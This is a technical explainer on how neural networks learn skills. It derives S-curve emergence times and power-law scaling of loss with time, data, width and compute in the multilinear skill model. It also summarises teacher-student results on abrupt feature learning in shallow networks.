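f = a_1·b_1·g_1 + a_2·b_2·g_2 + …

The correct output is S·(g_1 + g_2 + …), which is +S or −S on every input. For each skill, training therefore only has to raise the product a_k·b_k, the skill strength R_k, from its small starting value to S. The model is called "multilinear" because its output is linear in the a's for fixed b's and in the b's for fixed a's.

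The functions never overlap, because exactly one of them is non-zero on any input. On an input from skill k the model outputs R_k·g_k and the correct answer is S·g_k, so the error is (S − R_k)·g_k. Its square is (S − R_k)², since g_k² = 1. A share p_k of inputs belongs to skill k, so the average squared error, with the customary factor of one half, is

L = ½·[p_1·(S − R_1)² + p_2·(S − R_2)² + …].

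Each term contains the two weights of a single skill, so the model learns each skill independently and decoupling is exact. Changing a_2, for example, has no effect on the loss for skill 5. If the functions do not overlap, any loss that averages over examples would split this way, including cross-entropy. Squared loss also splits when the functions overlap but are uncorrelated, because the cross terms average to zero.

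### Solving the equation for one skill

With very small steps and a learning rate η, gradient descent gives

da_k/dt = η·p_k·b_k·(S − R_k) and db_k/dt = η·p_k·a_k·(S − R_k).

By the product rule, R_k then changes at the rate η·p_k·(a_k² + b_k²)·(S − R_k). If the two weights start out equal, they receive identical pushes and stay equal, so a_k² + b_k² = 2R_k and

dR_k/dt = 2η·p_k·R_k·(S − R_k).

This is the S-curve rule dr/dt = λ·r·(1 − r), with r = R_k/S and λ = 2η·p_k·S. To solve it, take the ratio of the learned part to the missing part, R_k/(S − R_k). Under this equation the logarithm of the ratio rises at the constant rate 2η·p_k·S. The ratio itself therefore grows exponentially, and solving for R_k gives

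R_k(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2η·p_k·S·t)).

The formula contains the skill's frequency, its starting strength, the target size and the learning rate, and nothing about any other skill.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the same equation a decade earlier, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. They studied a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, and split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. For small, suitably aligned starting weights, the strength u of a mode obeys τ·du/dt = 2u·(s − u), where s measures how strongly the two patterns correlate and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to s. In the skill model the corresponding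 correlation, between g_k and the correct answer, is p_k·S, so a rare skill behaves like a mode with small s.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of networks learning to associate 32 input patterns with 1,000 features each. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a network with nonlinear (tanh) neurons. They warned that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

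### Why a product of two weights produces a plateau

Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight. If S = 1 and a = b = 0.001, the skill strength starts at one millionth, and each weight moves a thousand times more slowly than a single weight would in the same position. Their product rises half a million times more slowly, at 2η·p_k·10^(−6) instead of η·p_k. As a grows, it speeds up b, which in turn speeds up a. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual effect the dynamical feedback principle and argue that it accounts for sudden learning and several other puzzles about neural networks.

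If both weights are exactly zero, both gradients are zero and the model never learns the skill. Saxe and colleagues show that this point is unstable. Small equal weights move away from it slowly at first, which produces the plateau, and a·b eventually converges to its target.

The plateau depends on both weights being small. Gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, their product, the skill strength, starts at zero but rises from the first step, because a is already large enough to make b change quickly. So a network can start with every skill at zero strength and still show no plateau if one layer has much larger weights than the other.

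### When each skill appears

Setting R_k/S equal to a small threshold ε and solving for t gives the emergence time:

t_k = [1/(2η·p_k·S)] · ln[(S/R_k(0) − 1)/(1/ε − 1)].

If all skills start at the same strength, the logarithm is the same for every skill, so t_k is proportional to 1/p_k, and hence to k^(α+1). With α = 0.6, the tenth skill takes about 40 times as long to emerge as the first, and the hundredth about 1,600 times as long. This proportionality follows from the equations of gradient descent, whereas the counting argument had to assume it.

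The rise time, which the skill takes to go from ε to 1 − ε, is

[1/(η·p_k·S)] · ln(1/ε − 1).

The rise time is also proportional to k^(α+1), so the hundredth skill takes 1,600 times as long as the first both to appear and to rise. Late skills therefore rise gradually in ordinary time and look abrupt only compared with the wait before them.

Time enters the solution only through the product p_k·t, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same learning curve ten times more slowly. On a logarithmic time axis, every skill therefore traces the same S-shaped curve, shifted sideways. A smaller starting strength makes the curve steeper on this axis, because it lengthens the wait but leaves the rise time unchanged. In the table, the threshold is 5% and the unit of time is 1/(2η·p_k·S).

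| Starting strength R_k(0)/S | Time to reach 5% | Time to reach 95% | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| 10^(−4) | 6.3 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| 10^(−6) | 10.9 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| 10^(−12) | 24.7 | 30.6 | 1.2 |

At a starting strength of 10^(−6), the value Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations, training for 1.5 times as long takes a skill from barely present to nearly complete. If the model were tested only at training times a factor of ten apart, the skill would usually be absent at one test and complete at the next.

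The curves become true steps only in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a phase transition such as freezing, which in theory is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In this analogy, the logarithm of the inverse starting scale corresponds to system size. Because a logarithm grows slowly, even very small starting weights leave the curves visibly rounded.

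### Do skills finish one at a time?

The loss curve follows quickly from the emergence times if the model finishes each skill before the next one emerges. Learning skill k then removes a fraction α/k of the remaining loss, as in the quanta model, while the emergence time grows by a fraction (α+1)/k between skill k and the next. The loss therefore falls as a power law in time, with exponent α/(α+1), the ratio of the two fractions. Nam and colleagues use this argument for intuition. They call the pattern stage-like training and note that it requires a sufficiently small starting strength.

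With α = 0.6, a starting strength of 10^(−6) and a 5% threshold, every skill's rise time is 0.54 times its emergence time. The gap between the emergence of skill k and skill k+1 is ((k+1)/k)^1.6 − 1 times the emergence time of skill k, a factor that shrinks as k grows. The table gives times in units of the first skill's emergence time.

| Skill | Reaches 5% | Reaches 95% | Next skill reaches 5% |
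|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 61.4 | 46.4 |
| 100 | 1,585 | 2,443 | 1,610 |

Skill 3 finishes just before skill 4 emerges, but skill 4 is still unfinished when skill 5 emerges, and the overlap keeps growing after that. When skill 100 emerges, the model is partway through learning 23 others.

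Smaller starting weights barely help separate the skills. Separating the first ten would take a starting strength of about 10^(−17). Separating the first hundred would take about 10^(−161), which would require each weight to be far smaller than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Nam and colleagues computed their loss curves with a starting strength of 10^(−2), at which even the first two skills overlap when α = 0.6.

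### The loss law without separate stages

The exponent does not depend on the stages. Let h be the share of a skill's original loss that remains at time t. In the multilinear model h = (1 − R_k/S)², which depends only on p_k·t. The total loss is therefore

L(t) = (S²/2)·Σ p_k·h(p_k·t), with p_k = A·k^(−(α+1)),

where A makes the frequencies add up to 1. With a long list of skills, an integral over k approximates the sum. Now change the variable from k to u = t·k^(−(α+1)). Then p_k = A·u/t and k = (t/u)^(1/(α+1)), and the integral becomes

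L(t) ≈ [S²·A/(2(α+1))] · t^(−α/(α+1)) · ∫ u^(−1/(α+1))·h(A·u) du,

with u running from 0 to t. As t grows, the integral settles to a constant, because h is nearly zero for large u. What remains is a power law in time with exponent α/(α+1).

Equivalently, multiplying the training time by 2^(α+1) puts skill 2k exactly where skill k was before. The whole pattern of finished, half-finished and untouched skills moves to double the rank, and the loss shrinks by a factor of 2^α. For α = 0.6, tripling the training time cuts the loss by about a third. This holds however many skills are in progress at once, as long as the pattern keeps its shape.

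Nam and colleagues prove the exponent for unlimited data and a model with enough skill functions that time is the only limit. The starting strengths can differ, as long as they all lie between some fixed positive value and half the target.

The derivation never used the shape of h. Any learning curve that depends only on p_k·t gives the same exponent, provided that the loss on a single skill eventually falls faster than the total does. Nam and colleagues point out a case with no plateau at all. Replace each product a_k·b_k with a single weight w_k, so that the model is linear, and start the weights at zero. The solution is then

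R_k(t)/S = 1 − e^(−η·p_k·t),

which rises fastest at the very start. It depends only on p_k·t, so the total loss again falls with exponent α/(α+1).

The two models learn individual skills quite differently. With α = 0.6, when the linear model has learned 95% of the first skill, it has already learned 63% of the second and 40% of the third. From a starting strength of 10^(−6), the multilinear model has learned only 0.03% of the second skill when it has learned 95% of the first. Yet with S = 1 and equal learning rates, the two total losses differ at late times only by a constant factor of about three and appear as parallel lines on logarithmic axes.

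A smooth power law in the total loss, even with a measured exponent of α/(α+1), is therefore not evidence that a network learns its skills abruptly, because skills that improve gradually from the first step would produce the same power law. Distinguishing the two cases requires the learning curves of individual skills.

The law depends on power-law frequencies. Ziyin and colleagues consider a more general case, in which skill k learns at a speed proportional to k^(−α_2) and accounts for a share of the loss proportional to k^(−α_1), and find an exponent of (α_1 − 1)/α_2. In the skill model both powers equal α + 1, which gives α/(α+1) again. They tested the general formula on a network whose inputs were cosine waves with strengths they set to follow a power law. Its loss followed the predicted law closely, with a slightly steeper slope that they attribute to the size of the starting weights.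 An ordinary network that learned the same target from the raw input showed no power law. They assume a power-law spectrum and leave open whether real data and architectures produce one.

The law also breaks down when the number of skills is finite, as in Hutter's word-count example. Nam and colleagues computed the loss for 50,000 skills with α = 0.1, and it fell faster than the formula predicts. According to the correction they derived, the slope is already nearly double the formula's value when the loss has fallen by half.

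### Tests on trained networks

A real network has to construct the parity functions from the raw bits, which takes extra time. Nam and colleagues account for this by multiplying the learning speed in the sigmoid formula by a constant, B². (Their model as written gives a factor of B, not B², but the predicted curves are the same because they fit the value to data.) They trained a two-layer network on a single parity task, fitted the formula to its learning curve and got B² = 1/22, so the network learns about 22 times more slowly than the idealised model.

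They then trained the same kind of network on five skills at once, with α = 0.6, and used the constant without refitting it. The network had 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons and 32 task bits in its input, with three relevant bits for each skill. They trained it by plain gradient descent on fresh batches of 4,000 examples. The formula's predictions of when each skill would emerge agreed well with averages over at least ten runs.

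The constant multiplies every skill's emergence time by the same factor, so it can't affect the ratios between those times. The formula puts the fifth skill 13 times as late as the first only because it is 13 times rarer. The test therefore supports the claims that emergence time was inversely proportional to frequency and that the presence of four other skills did not noticeably change how fast the network learned each one.

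Three features of the set-up made that outcome more likely. It used plain gradient descent, which lacks the rescaling that helps Adam learn rare tasks faster. It had only five skills, and no two of them shared a relevant bit, whereas in the 500-task dataset each bit was relevant to about 15 tasks on average.

Nam and colleagues suggest that a network behaves as if its skills were decoupled because the weights useful for a frequent skill change much faster than those useful for a rare one. The network then learns one skill at a time, and the skills have little chance to interfere. But the overlap calculation shows that this separation holds only for the first few skills. In a five-skill experiment, most of the learning takes place where skills are well separated, so the good fit is weak evidence about what happens around the hundredth skill.

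Nam and colleagues repeated the timing test on a small transformer with one block and four attention heads. They trained it on five skills with α = 0.9, using gradient descent with momentum, and recorded when each skill reached 5% of its target in five runs. The emergence times followed k^(α+1), which makes the fifth skill's time about 21 times the first's. The test checks only the spacing, and only for five skills, but it shows that the same spacing can occur outside networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

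Ziyin and colleagues offer a reason why such different architectures might behave alike. A layer is a sum of interchangeable units, such as neurons or attention heads. They prove that if all the weights are small and the units respond smoothly, the output depends, to a first approximation, only on products of pairs of weights within a unit. The architecture determines which pairs count. When the data also separate into uncorrelated features, each feature follows the sigmoid equation. They trained fully connected, convolutional and attention models alongside their pairwise approximations, using three optimisers including Adam. The models and their approximations matched almost exactly at a starting weight scale of 0.01 and visibly diverged at 0.2. The proof does not cover the ReLU neurons in Nam and colleagues' experiments, because ReLU is not smooth at zero.

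The sigmoid formula predicts the end of learning less well than the beginning. In the two-layer network, each skill emerged at about the predicted time but took longer than predicted to reach full strength. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the network needing several neurons to express one parity. Each neuron contributes part of the skill strength along its own roughly S-shaped curve, and some are slower than others.

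They illustrate this with a network of three ReLU neurons that learns the parity of three bits. Two of the neurons reach their final contribution at about the same time, while the third takes about twice as long. The total strength rises quickly while the first two learn, then slowly until the third catches up. A single sigmoid can match the start of this curve or its long tail, but not both. The formula is therefore better at predicting when a network will first show a skill than when it will master it.

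## How much data and how many neurons a skill needs in the multilinear model

The time law assumes unlimited data and a function for every skill. Nam and colleagues also solve the cases where data or functions are limited. If training repeats a fixed set of D examples, d_k of which belong to skill k, the S-curve keeps its form, but the observed share d_k/D replaces the frequency p_k.

### One example per skill

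With unlimited training time, R_k eventually reaches S if the training set contains at least one example of skill k (d_k > 0), and otherwise stays at its starting value. One example is enough because the model already has g_k and only has to learn a single number, the product a_k·b_k. Nam and colleagues compare this with the way language models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, and speculate that the built-in functions stand in for part of what pre-training provides.

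The expected loss therefore depends on the chance that a skill never comes up, as it does for Hutter's lookup table. Each missed skill has a loss of about S²/2 on its own inputs, so the loss is the same sum with a constant in front:

L(D) = (S²/2)·Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D.

For rare skills, (1 − p_k)^D is close to e^(−D·p_k). That depends only on D·p_k, so the change of variable behind the time law works again, with D in place of t:

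L(D) ≈ (S²/2)·[A^(1/(α+1))/(α+1)]·Γ(α/(α+1))·D^(−α/(α+1)).

A is again the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1, and the gamma function Γ gives the value of the remaining integral. With α = 0.6 and infinitely many skills, a fraction of about 0.88·D^(−0.375) of the starting loss remains after D examples, or 6.6% after a thousand and 0.5% after a million.

### One function per skill

Now let data and time be unlimited, and give the model functions for only the N most frequent skills. Each of these reaches full strength, and the model never learns the others. The loss is

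L(N) = (S²/2)·(p_(N+1) + p_(N+2) + …) ≈ (S²/2)·N^(−α)/(α·ζ(α+1)).

This is the tail sum of the quanta model, with two weights needed for each skill. For α = 0.6, a model that has learned ten skills has 18% of its starting loss left, and one that has learned a hundred has 4.6%. If the list of skills is finite and the model covers a share γ of it, the loss is the value for an infinite list multiplied by 1 − γ^α. This correction is largest when α is small. At α = 0.1, a model that covers a tenth of all skills has only a fifth of the loss given by the infinite-list formula.

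Nam and colleagues assume here that the model learns the most frequent functions first, whereas in the time law the order of skills followed from the equations of gradient descent. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which skills a narrow network learns.

Neither law depends on the product of two weights. A linear model with a single weight per skill ends training with the same skill strengths, and therefore the same loss, although the strengths change differently during training. Thresholds in data or width are therefore not evidence of the feedback between layers that causes plateaus in time.

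### Dividing a compute budget

The cost of training is roughly the size of the model times the length of training, so Nam and colleagues define compute as C = N·T, where T is the training time. With unlimited data and constants left out, the loss is

L ≈ N^(−α) + T^(−α/(α+1)).

The first term comes from skills for which the model has no function, and the second from skills that it has not had time to learn. Raising N by 1% lowers the first term by α% of its value, and raising T by 1% lowers the second by α/(α+1)% of its value. At the best split these two gains are equal, since otherwise moving some of the budget would help. N^(−α) is then proportional to T^(−α/(α+1)), so

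T ∝ N^(α+1).

Combining this with N·T = C gives N ∝ C^(1/(α+2)) and T ∝ C^((α+1)/(α+2)), and the loss falls as C^(−α/(α+2)). (The derivation in the paper's appendix prints the first relation the wrong way round, as T^(α+1) ∝ N. Its next line and the summary table in the main text both agree with T ∝ N^(α+1).)

The rule amounts to training just long enough to learn the last skill the model has room for, because the emergence time of skill N grows as N^(α+1). Nam and colleagues computed loss curves for models with 10 to 10,000 functions. Each curve fell and then levelled off, and the best use of a given budget was at the point where a curve began to level off.

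No other split gives a better exponent. The loss is at least of the order of the larger of the two terms, which is never below a weighted geometric mean of them. With weights of 1/(α+2) on the first term and (α+1)/(α+2) on the second, that mean is exactly (N·T)^(−α/(α+2)).

For α = 0.6, doubling the number of skills cuts the loss by a third but takes three times the training time and therefore six times the compute. Loss falls as compute to the power −0.23, compared with −0.6 for the number of skills and −0.375 for training time or data.

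No single α fits both the parameter and data exponents that Kaplan and colleagues report for language models, but their data exponent and their compute exponent of 0.050 both give α = 0.105. This agreement is suggestive, though exponents this small are sensitive to the loss floor, which their fits left out.

### When a resource counts as unlimited

Each law assumes that only one resource is scarce. Nam and colleagues prove how large the others must be for this to hold. In the table, T is in units of 1/(η·S), ≫ means "much larger than", and ε is any small positive number.

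| Scarce resource | Loss falls as | Conditions on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Time | T^(−α/(α+1)) | N^(α+1) ≫ T; D ≫ T³ and D ≫ N·T² |
| Data | D^(−α/(α+1)) | N^(α+1) ≫ D; T ≫ D·(log D)^(1+ε) |
| Functions | N^(−α) | T ≫ N^(α+1); D ≫ T³ |
| Compute | C^(−α/(α+2)) | T in proportion to N^(α+1); D ≫ T³ |

Most of these follow from the rank of the rarest skill the model has learned. With D examples, the model learns skills down to a rank of about D^(1/(α+1)), so it has more functions than it needs if N is well above that rank. For α = 0.6, a model with 100 functions is limited by data when D is far below 1,600 and by its number of functions when D is far above it. The data law includes a condition on time to account for skills with only one example in the training set. The model learns such a skill at a speed proportional to 1/D, so learning it takes a time proportional to D.

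The condition D ≫ T³ is probably stricter than necessary. The rarest skills learned by time T have frequencies around 1/T, so a training set contains many examples of each once D is well above T. The cube comes from the proof, which bounds the random difference between d_k/D and p_k.

The laws also assume an endless list of skills. When the list ends at skill N, the corrected time law is

dL/dT ≈ −[α/(α+1)]·(L + L_C)/T, with L_C ≈ (S²/2)·A·N^(−α)/α.

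L_C is the loss that skills beyond the end of the list would add if the list continued. The power law therefore applies to L + L_C, and L falls faster. With 50,000 skills, L_C is 0.1% of the starting loss at α = 0.6, 3% at α = 0.3, and 47% at α = 0.1. Getting L_C below 1% at α = 0.1 would take about 6 × 10^19 skills. If language models have an α near 0.1, the loss curve should bend visibly for any realistic number of skills. A fit with an adjustable floor would hide the bend, because it could compensate for L_C by setting the floor too low.

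### A network that needs D_c examples

A trained network has no built-in g_k and needs far more than one example of a skill. Nam and colleagues imitate this by splitting g_k into D_c elementary functions. These functions are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1 on inputs from skill k, and they are zero on all other inputs. g_k is their sum divided by √D_c. The model now has to find D_c coefficients for each skill.

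Each example of the skill supplies one equation for these unknowns. If D_c = 2, the correct pair of coefficients is a point in a plane. One example restricts that point to a line, and gradient descent from very small weights ends at the point on the line closest to the origin. On average this recovers half of the target's squared length. A second example gives another line, which crosses the first at the target. With more unknowns, d_k examples recover on average a fraction d_k/D_c of the squared length, so the loss on the skill is (S²/2)·(1 − d_k/D_c) until d_k reaches D_c, and zero after that.

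Nam and colleagues turn this loss into a skill strength:

R_k = S·(1 − √(1 − d_k/D_c)) if d_k < D_c, and R_k = S otherwise.

The conversion uses L_k = ½·(S − R_k)², which holds only if the model's output on the skill is a multiple of g_k. Below the threshold it generally isn't, because the output also contains wrong combinations of the elementary functions that happen to fit the few examples available. The paper defines skill strength as the average of the output times g_k over inputs from that skill, and by this definition R_k = S·d_k/D_c, a straight line. The threshold is the same either way, but the values below it differ:

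| Examples seen, as a share of D_c | Strength by the published formula | Strength by the paper's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 13% | 25% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

### A network that needs N_c neurons

A single hidden neuron cannot compute a parity either. In the version for network width, each skill needs N_c basis functions and the model has N in total, where N is now the number of hidden neurons. The first N_c go to skill 1, the next N_c to skill 2, and so on. If the last skill to receive any gets only r, its strength is S·r/N_c. For example, with ten neurons and four needed per skill, skills 1 and 2 would have full strength, skill 3 half strength, and skills 4 and 5 zero.

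Filling the model in this order is again an assumption, but Nam and colleagues offer an argument for it in their 2025 *Position* paper. They suggest that staged training lets frequent skills use any limited resource first, because these skills develop while the rare ones are still on their plateaus.

### Forecasts for five skills

Nam and colleagues fitted both constants to networks trained on a single parity task with three relevant bits, getting D_c = 800 from the data curve and N_c = 4 from the width curve. N_c is close to the three ReLU neurons in their worked example of a lone three-bit parity. D_c is far above the roughly 13 examples that contain enough information to identify three positions out of 32, so it measures how efficiently this network and training method learn the task, and it could differ for another network.

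With five skills and α = 0.6, these constants predict that each skill needs about 800/p_k training examples in total, and four neurons beyond those that the more frequent skills use.

| Skill | Share of examples | Training examples needed | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 17,700 | 20 |

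Because the threshold is so high, chance in the sampling shifts the total needed for skill 5 by only about 600 examples.

To test the data forecasts, Nam and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on fixed datasets for 500,000 steps and repeated the experiment ten times. With 17,700 examples and a batch size of 2,000, that is more than 50,000 passes through the data, so training time was not the limiting factor. To test the width forecasts, they used fresh data and repeated the experiment 50 times. They trained these networks with Adam instead of plain gradient descent because a network with too few neurons easily gets stuck where the loss is nearly flat.

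In both experiments, the constants from the single-skill networks roughly predicted where each of the five skills emerged. As with time, one constant sets where the first skill emerges, and the skill frequencies then determine where the others do. The data test therefore mainly supports decoupling. When the dataset contains the 800 examples skill 5 needs, it also contains about 16,900 examples of other skills, and these did not greatly change how many examples skill 5 needed.

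The switch to Adam makes the width test harder to interpret. Nam and colleagues expect both optimisers to reach the same solution with unlimited data if they learn the skills in the same order. But Liu and colleagues later found that Adam's settings alone can change how the loss scales with width, so N_c may also depend on the optimiser.

### Sharper jumps than predicted

The data forecast is accurate about the threshold but not about the approach to it. In the extended model, every example helps a little. With 5,000 training examples, skill 5 has appeared about 226 times and should have 15% of its full strength by the published formula, or 28% by the definition of skill strength. In the real networks, skill strength stayed lower when examples were few, then rose more abruptly. Nam and colleagues measured the networks' skill strength by the definition, as a correlation over 20,000 fresh inputs,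 but compared it with the formula, so the gap between the networks and the extended model is larger than their comparison suggests.

They conjecture that the cause is benign or tempered overfitting, in which a large network fits a few odd examples exactly without doing much damage to its other predictions. The network may treat a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise among the examples of common skills, and so need more examples to learn that skill. The extended model cannot overfit in this way because it keeps the skills strictly separate.

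Another possible explanation is that a half-learned parity is useless on new examples, while each elementary function in the extended model is a partial answer that correlates with the parity. If this is the main cause, a network trained on a single skill should jump just as abruptly, whereas the noise explanation requires other skills in the data.

### Rare skills that displace common ones

The results for width varied far more between runs than those for time or data. Nam and colleagues list the skill strengths from ten networks with ten hidden neurons, for which the model predicts full strength on skills 1 and 2 and half strength on skill 3. Eight of the ten roughly fit this pattern, learning the first two skills almost completely and never learning the last two. Skill 3 reached between 0.52 and 0.92 of full strength, averaging 0.71, so the prediction of 0.5 was too low. The best of these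 networks used about 3.5 neurons per skill.

The other two runs broke the frequency order. One network learned nothing of skill 3 but reached 0.78 on skill 4. The other reached only 0.04 on skill 2 and 0.88 on skill 3, and left skills 4 and 5 unlearned even though it should have had spare neurons. Learning skill 4 instead of skill 3 does little harm, because skill 3 comes up in 10% of examples and skill 4 in 6%. The second network, however, performs near chance on a fifth of its inputs.

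Nam and colleagues conclude that real networks favour frequent skills less strictly than their model does. They conjecture that in some runs the random starting weights suit a rarer skill, which then takes up neurons that a more common skill would otherwise have used. Michaud and colleagues suggested the same cause for their uneven width curve. This could be tested by training networks of the same width from many starting weights and checking whether those weights predict which skill a network fails to learn.

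When tasks differ in more than frequency, even an ideal network won't necessarily learn them in order of frequency. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a toy model built from linear regression tasks, the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest product of task frequency and usefulness within the task. Extra neurons may therefore go to refining a common task before any go to a rare one.

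## Networks that must discover their own features

The multilinear model has every parity function built in. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) instead trained a two-layer network that had to discover the many hidden features of its target. They proved that it finds these features one at a time, each abruptly, while its total loss falls along a power law.

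### The teacher and the student

The set-up has two networks. A fixed network, the teacher, computes the correct answers, and a second network, the student, learns from inputs and answers alone. Each input x is a list of d random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian). The teacher has P neurons, and its output is

f*(x) = a_1·σ(v_1·x) + a_2·σ(v_2·x) + … + a_P·σ(v_P·x).

Teacher neuron p responds only to the part of x along its own direction v_p. All teacher neurons use the same function σ, their directions are orthogonal, and their strengths fall as a_p ∝ p^(−β). The student has m neurons with the same σ. The squared length of a student neuron's weight vector acts as its strength, so training must turn each vector to the right direction and then give it the right length. Each step updates all the weights together, using one fresh example.

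Each direction is one skill. Every input has a component along every direction, so every example is polygenic, and skills differ in strength instead of frequency. The loss still splits into separate terms, because neurons with orthogonal weight vectors have uncorrelated outputs. Direction p accounts for a share of the starting loss proportional to a_p², which scales as p^(−2β). In the multilinear model, that share is proportional to p^(−(α+1)), so the two match when α = 2β − 1.

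### Why the search takes so long

The student's weight vectors start in random directions, and in high dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular. Let the overlap c be the cosine of the angle between a student neuron's weight vector and a teacher direction. At the start, c² averages 1/d, so with d = 2,048 a typical overlap is about 0.02.

How strongly gradient descent pulls the neuron towards the direction depends on σ. Almost any response function is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which up to scaling are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on. The information exponent, k, is the lowest degree that appears in the sum. For Gaussian inputs, two neurons that share a degree-k Hermite response have outputs with correlation c^k. The pull is proportional to the slope of this correlation, and so to c^(k−1). When k = 1, the pull is present from the first step. When k = 4 and the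 overlap is c = 0.02, the pull is about a hundred-thousandth as strong as it would be near full alignment. The neuron therefore barely moves for most of its training, a period that Ren and colleagues call the search phase.

The simplest case has one teacher neuron of strength a, and σ is the fourth Hermite polynomial. The overlap then grows at the rate 4a·c³. Its square, q = c², grows at the rate 2c·4a·c³, so while q is small

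dq/dt = 8a·q².

Dividing by q² shows that 1/q falls at the constant rate 8a. If q starts at v², then

q(t) = 1/(1/v² − 8a·t).

The formula goes to infinity at T = 1/(8a·v²). Near that time, a factor of 1 − q, whose effect is negligible until then, stops the growth at full alignment. Apart from the constant, the relevant weights in the stripped-down parity network with three hidden positions follow this equation. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas early doublings on an S-curve all take the same time. The table uses v² = 1/2,048 and includes the factor 1 − q.

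| Time as a share of T | Squared overlap q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 0.48% |
| 0.99 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 1.005 | 97% |

The rise from 5% to 95% takes 1.2% as long as the rise to 5%. A multilinear skill that also started at 0.05% would take more than twice as long to reach 95% as to reach 5%.

The neuron's strength s grows only after the neuron points in the right direction. It then follows ds/dt = 4s·(a − s), the S-curve equation of the multilinear model. Starting from s = 10⁻⁶a, the strength takes about 3.5/a to reach half its target, whereas the search takes about 256/a in 2,048 dimensions. Nearly all the delay therefore comes from finding the feature, and the plateau of the multilinear model is a brief last stage. The search time grows as d^(k/2−1)/a, which is d/a for k = 4 and d²/a for k = 6.

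### How neurons and directions pair up

In the multilinear model, decoupling is exact by design. A real student could fail to decouple, for example if all its neurons aligned with the strongest direction. Ren and colleagues prove that this does not happen if the student starts with tiny weights. Its output is then almost zero, so the neurons do not influence one another and each responds to the teacher alone. Once a neuron has aligned with a direction, it quickly grows to the right strength and removes that term from the error, so the term stops attracting other neurons. Ren and colleagues call this automatic deflation.

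Earlier analyses lacked this effect. *Learning shallow neural networks in high dimensions*, a set of slides by Wu, one of the paper's co-authors, describes methods that first train the student only to correlate with the target. With these methods, a direction keeps attracting neurons after one has found it, so nearly all the neurons end up on strong directions, and exponentially many are needed to reach the weak ones.

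The starting weights determine which neuron finds which direction. By the formula for T, the first pair to escape is the one with the largest product of strength and squared overlap. The remaining pairs can be predicted by removing that neuron and direction, then repeating with the largest remaining product. This rule, called greedy maximum selection, works because the escape is so sudden. If a rival neuron would reach the same direction 1% later than the winner, its squared overlap has grown only about a hundredfold by the time the winner escapes. In a million dimensions, that takes it from 0.0001% to 0.01%, after which the direction stops pulling on it. In 2,048 dimensions, the same growth takes it to about 5%, so the separation is less clean. The proof can guarantee only leads far smaller than 1%, which is one reason it needs a very large d.

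Because selection is greedy, the order in which directions are learned also follows their strength only roughly. Among a thousand random neurons, the best squared overlap with a given direction is typically about 12/d, and it varies by about 20% from one direction to another. With β = 0.8, this variation is enough to swap the tenth and twelfth directions. Nam and colleagues had conjectured that lucky starting weights let a rare skill displace a common one in their narrow networks. In this model, lucky starting weights mainly reorder skills of similar strength.

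### The sharp-transition theorem

Suppose the student has to learn P* of the P directions. The theorem assumes that:

- σ is an even function with an information exponent above 2, and is either a polynomial or has a bounded slope;
- P is at most a small power of d;
- the student has somewhat more than P* neurons, by a factor of about log P*;
- the starting weights and the learning rate are small enough.

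Then, with high probability, each of the P* matched pairs has its own transition time T_p. Until just before T_p, the neuron's squared overlap with its direction is below 1/√d and its strength is negligible. From just after T_p, the neuron is almost perfectly aligned with its direction and its strength is almost exactly a_p. The gap between "just before" and "just after" is a fraction of T_p that shrinks to zero as d grows. Unmatched neurons stay negligible throughout. The extra neurons give each direction several candidates, so no direction has to rely on a neuron with an unusually small initial overlap.

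The number of examples needed grows as d^(k−1) times a power of P. According to Ren and colleagues, a network with fixed features needs about d raised to the degree of σ. Learning features therefore requires far fewer examples when σ has a high degree but a low information exponent.

Wu gives the condition that P be much smaller than d^0.1, so 1,024 directions would require d far above 10^30. The theorem describes a limit, and only simulations can show whether networks of ordinary size behave the same way.

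### From transition times to a power law

Assume that every matched pair starts with the same squared overlap v². With a_p = p^(−β), the student finds direction p at time

T_p = p^β/(8v²).

The loss that remains is the sum of the squared strengths of the missing directions, which is approximately p^(1−2β)/(2β − 1). Solving the first formula for p gives p = (8v²·t)^(1/β), and substituting this into the second gives

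L(t) ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β).

A student with m neurons can learn about m directions, up to a logarithmic factor, so the loss stops falling at a level proportional to m^(1−2β). Both results need β > 1/2, because otherwise the weak directions together account for most of the loss. Ren and colleagues prove that the law still holds within constant factors when the starting overlaps are random.

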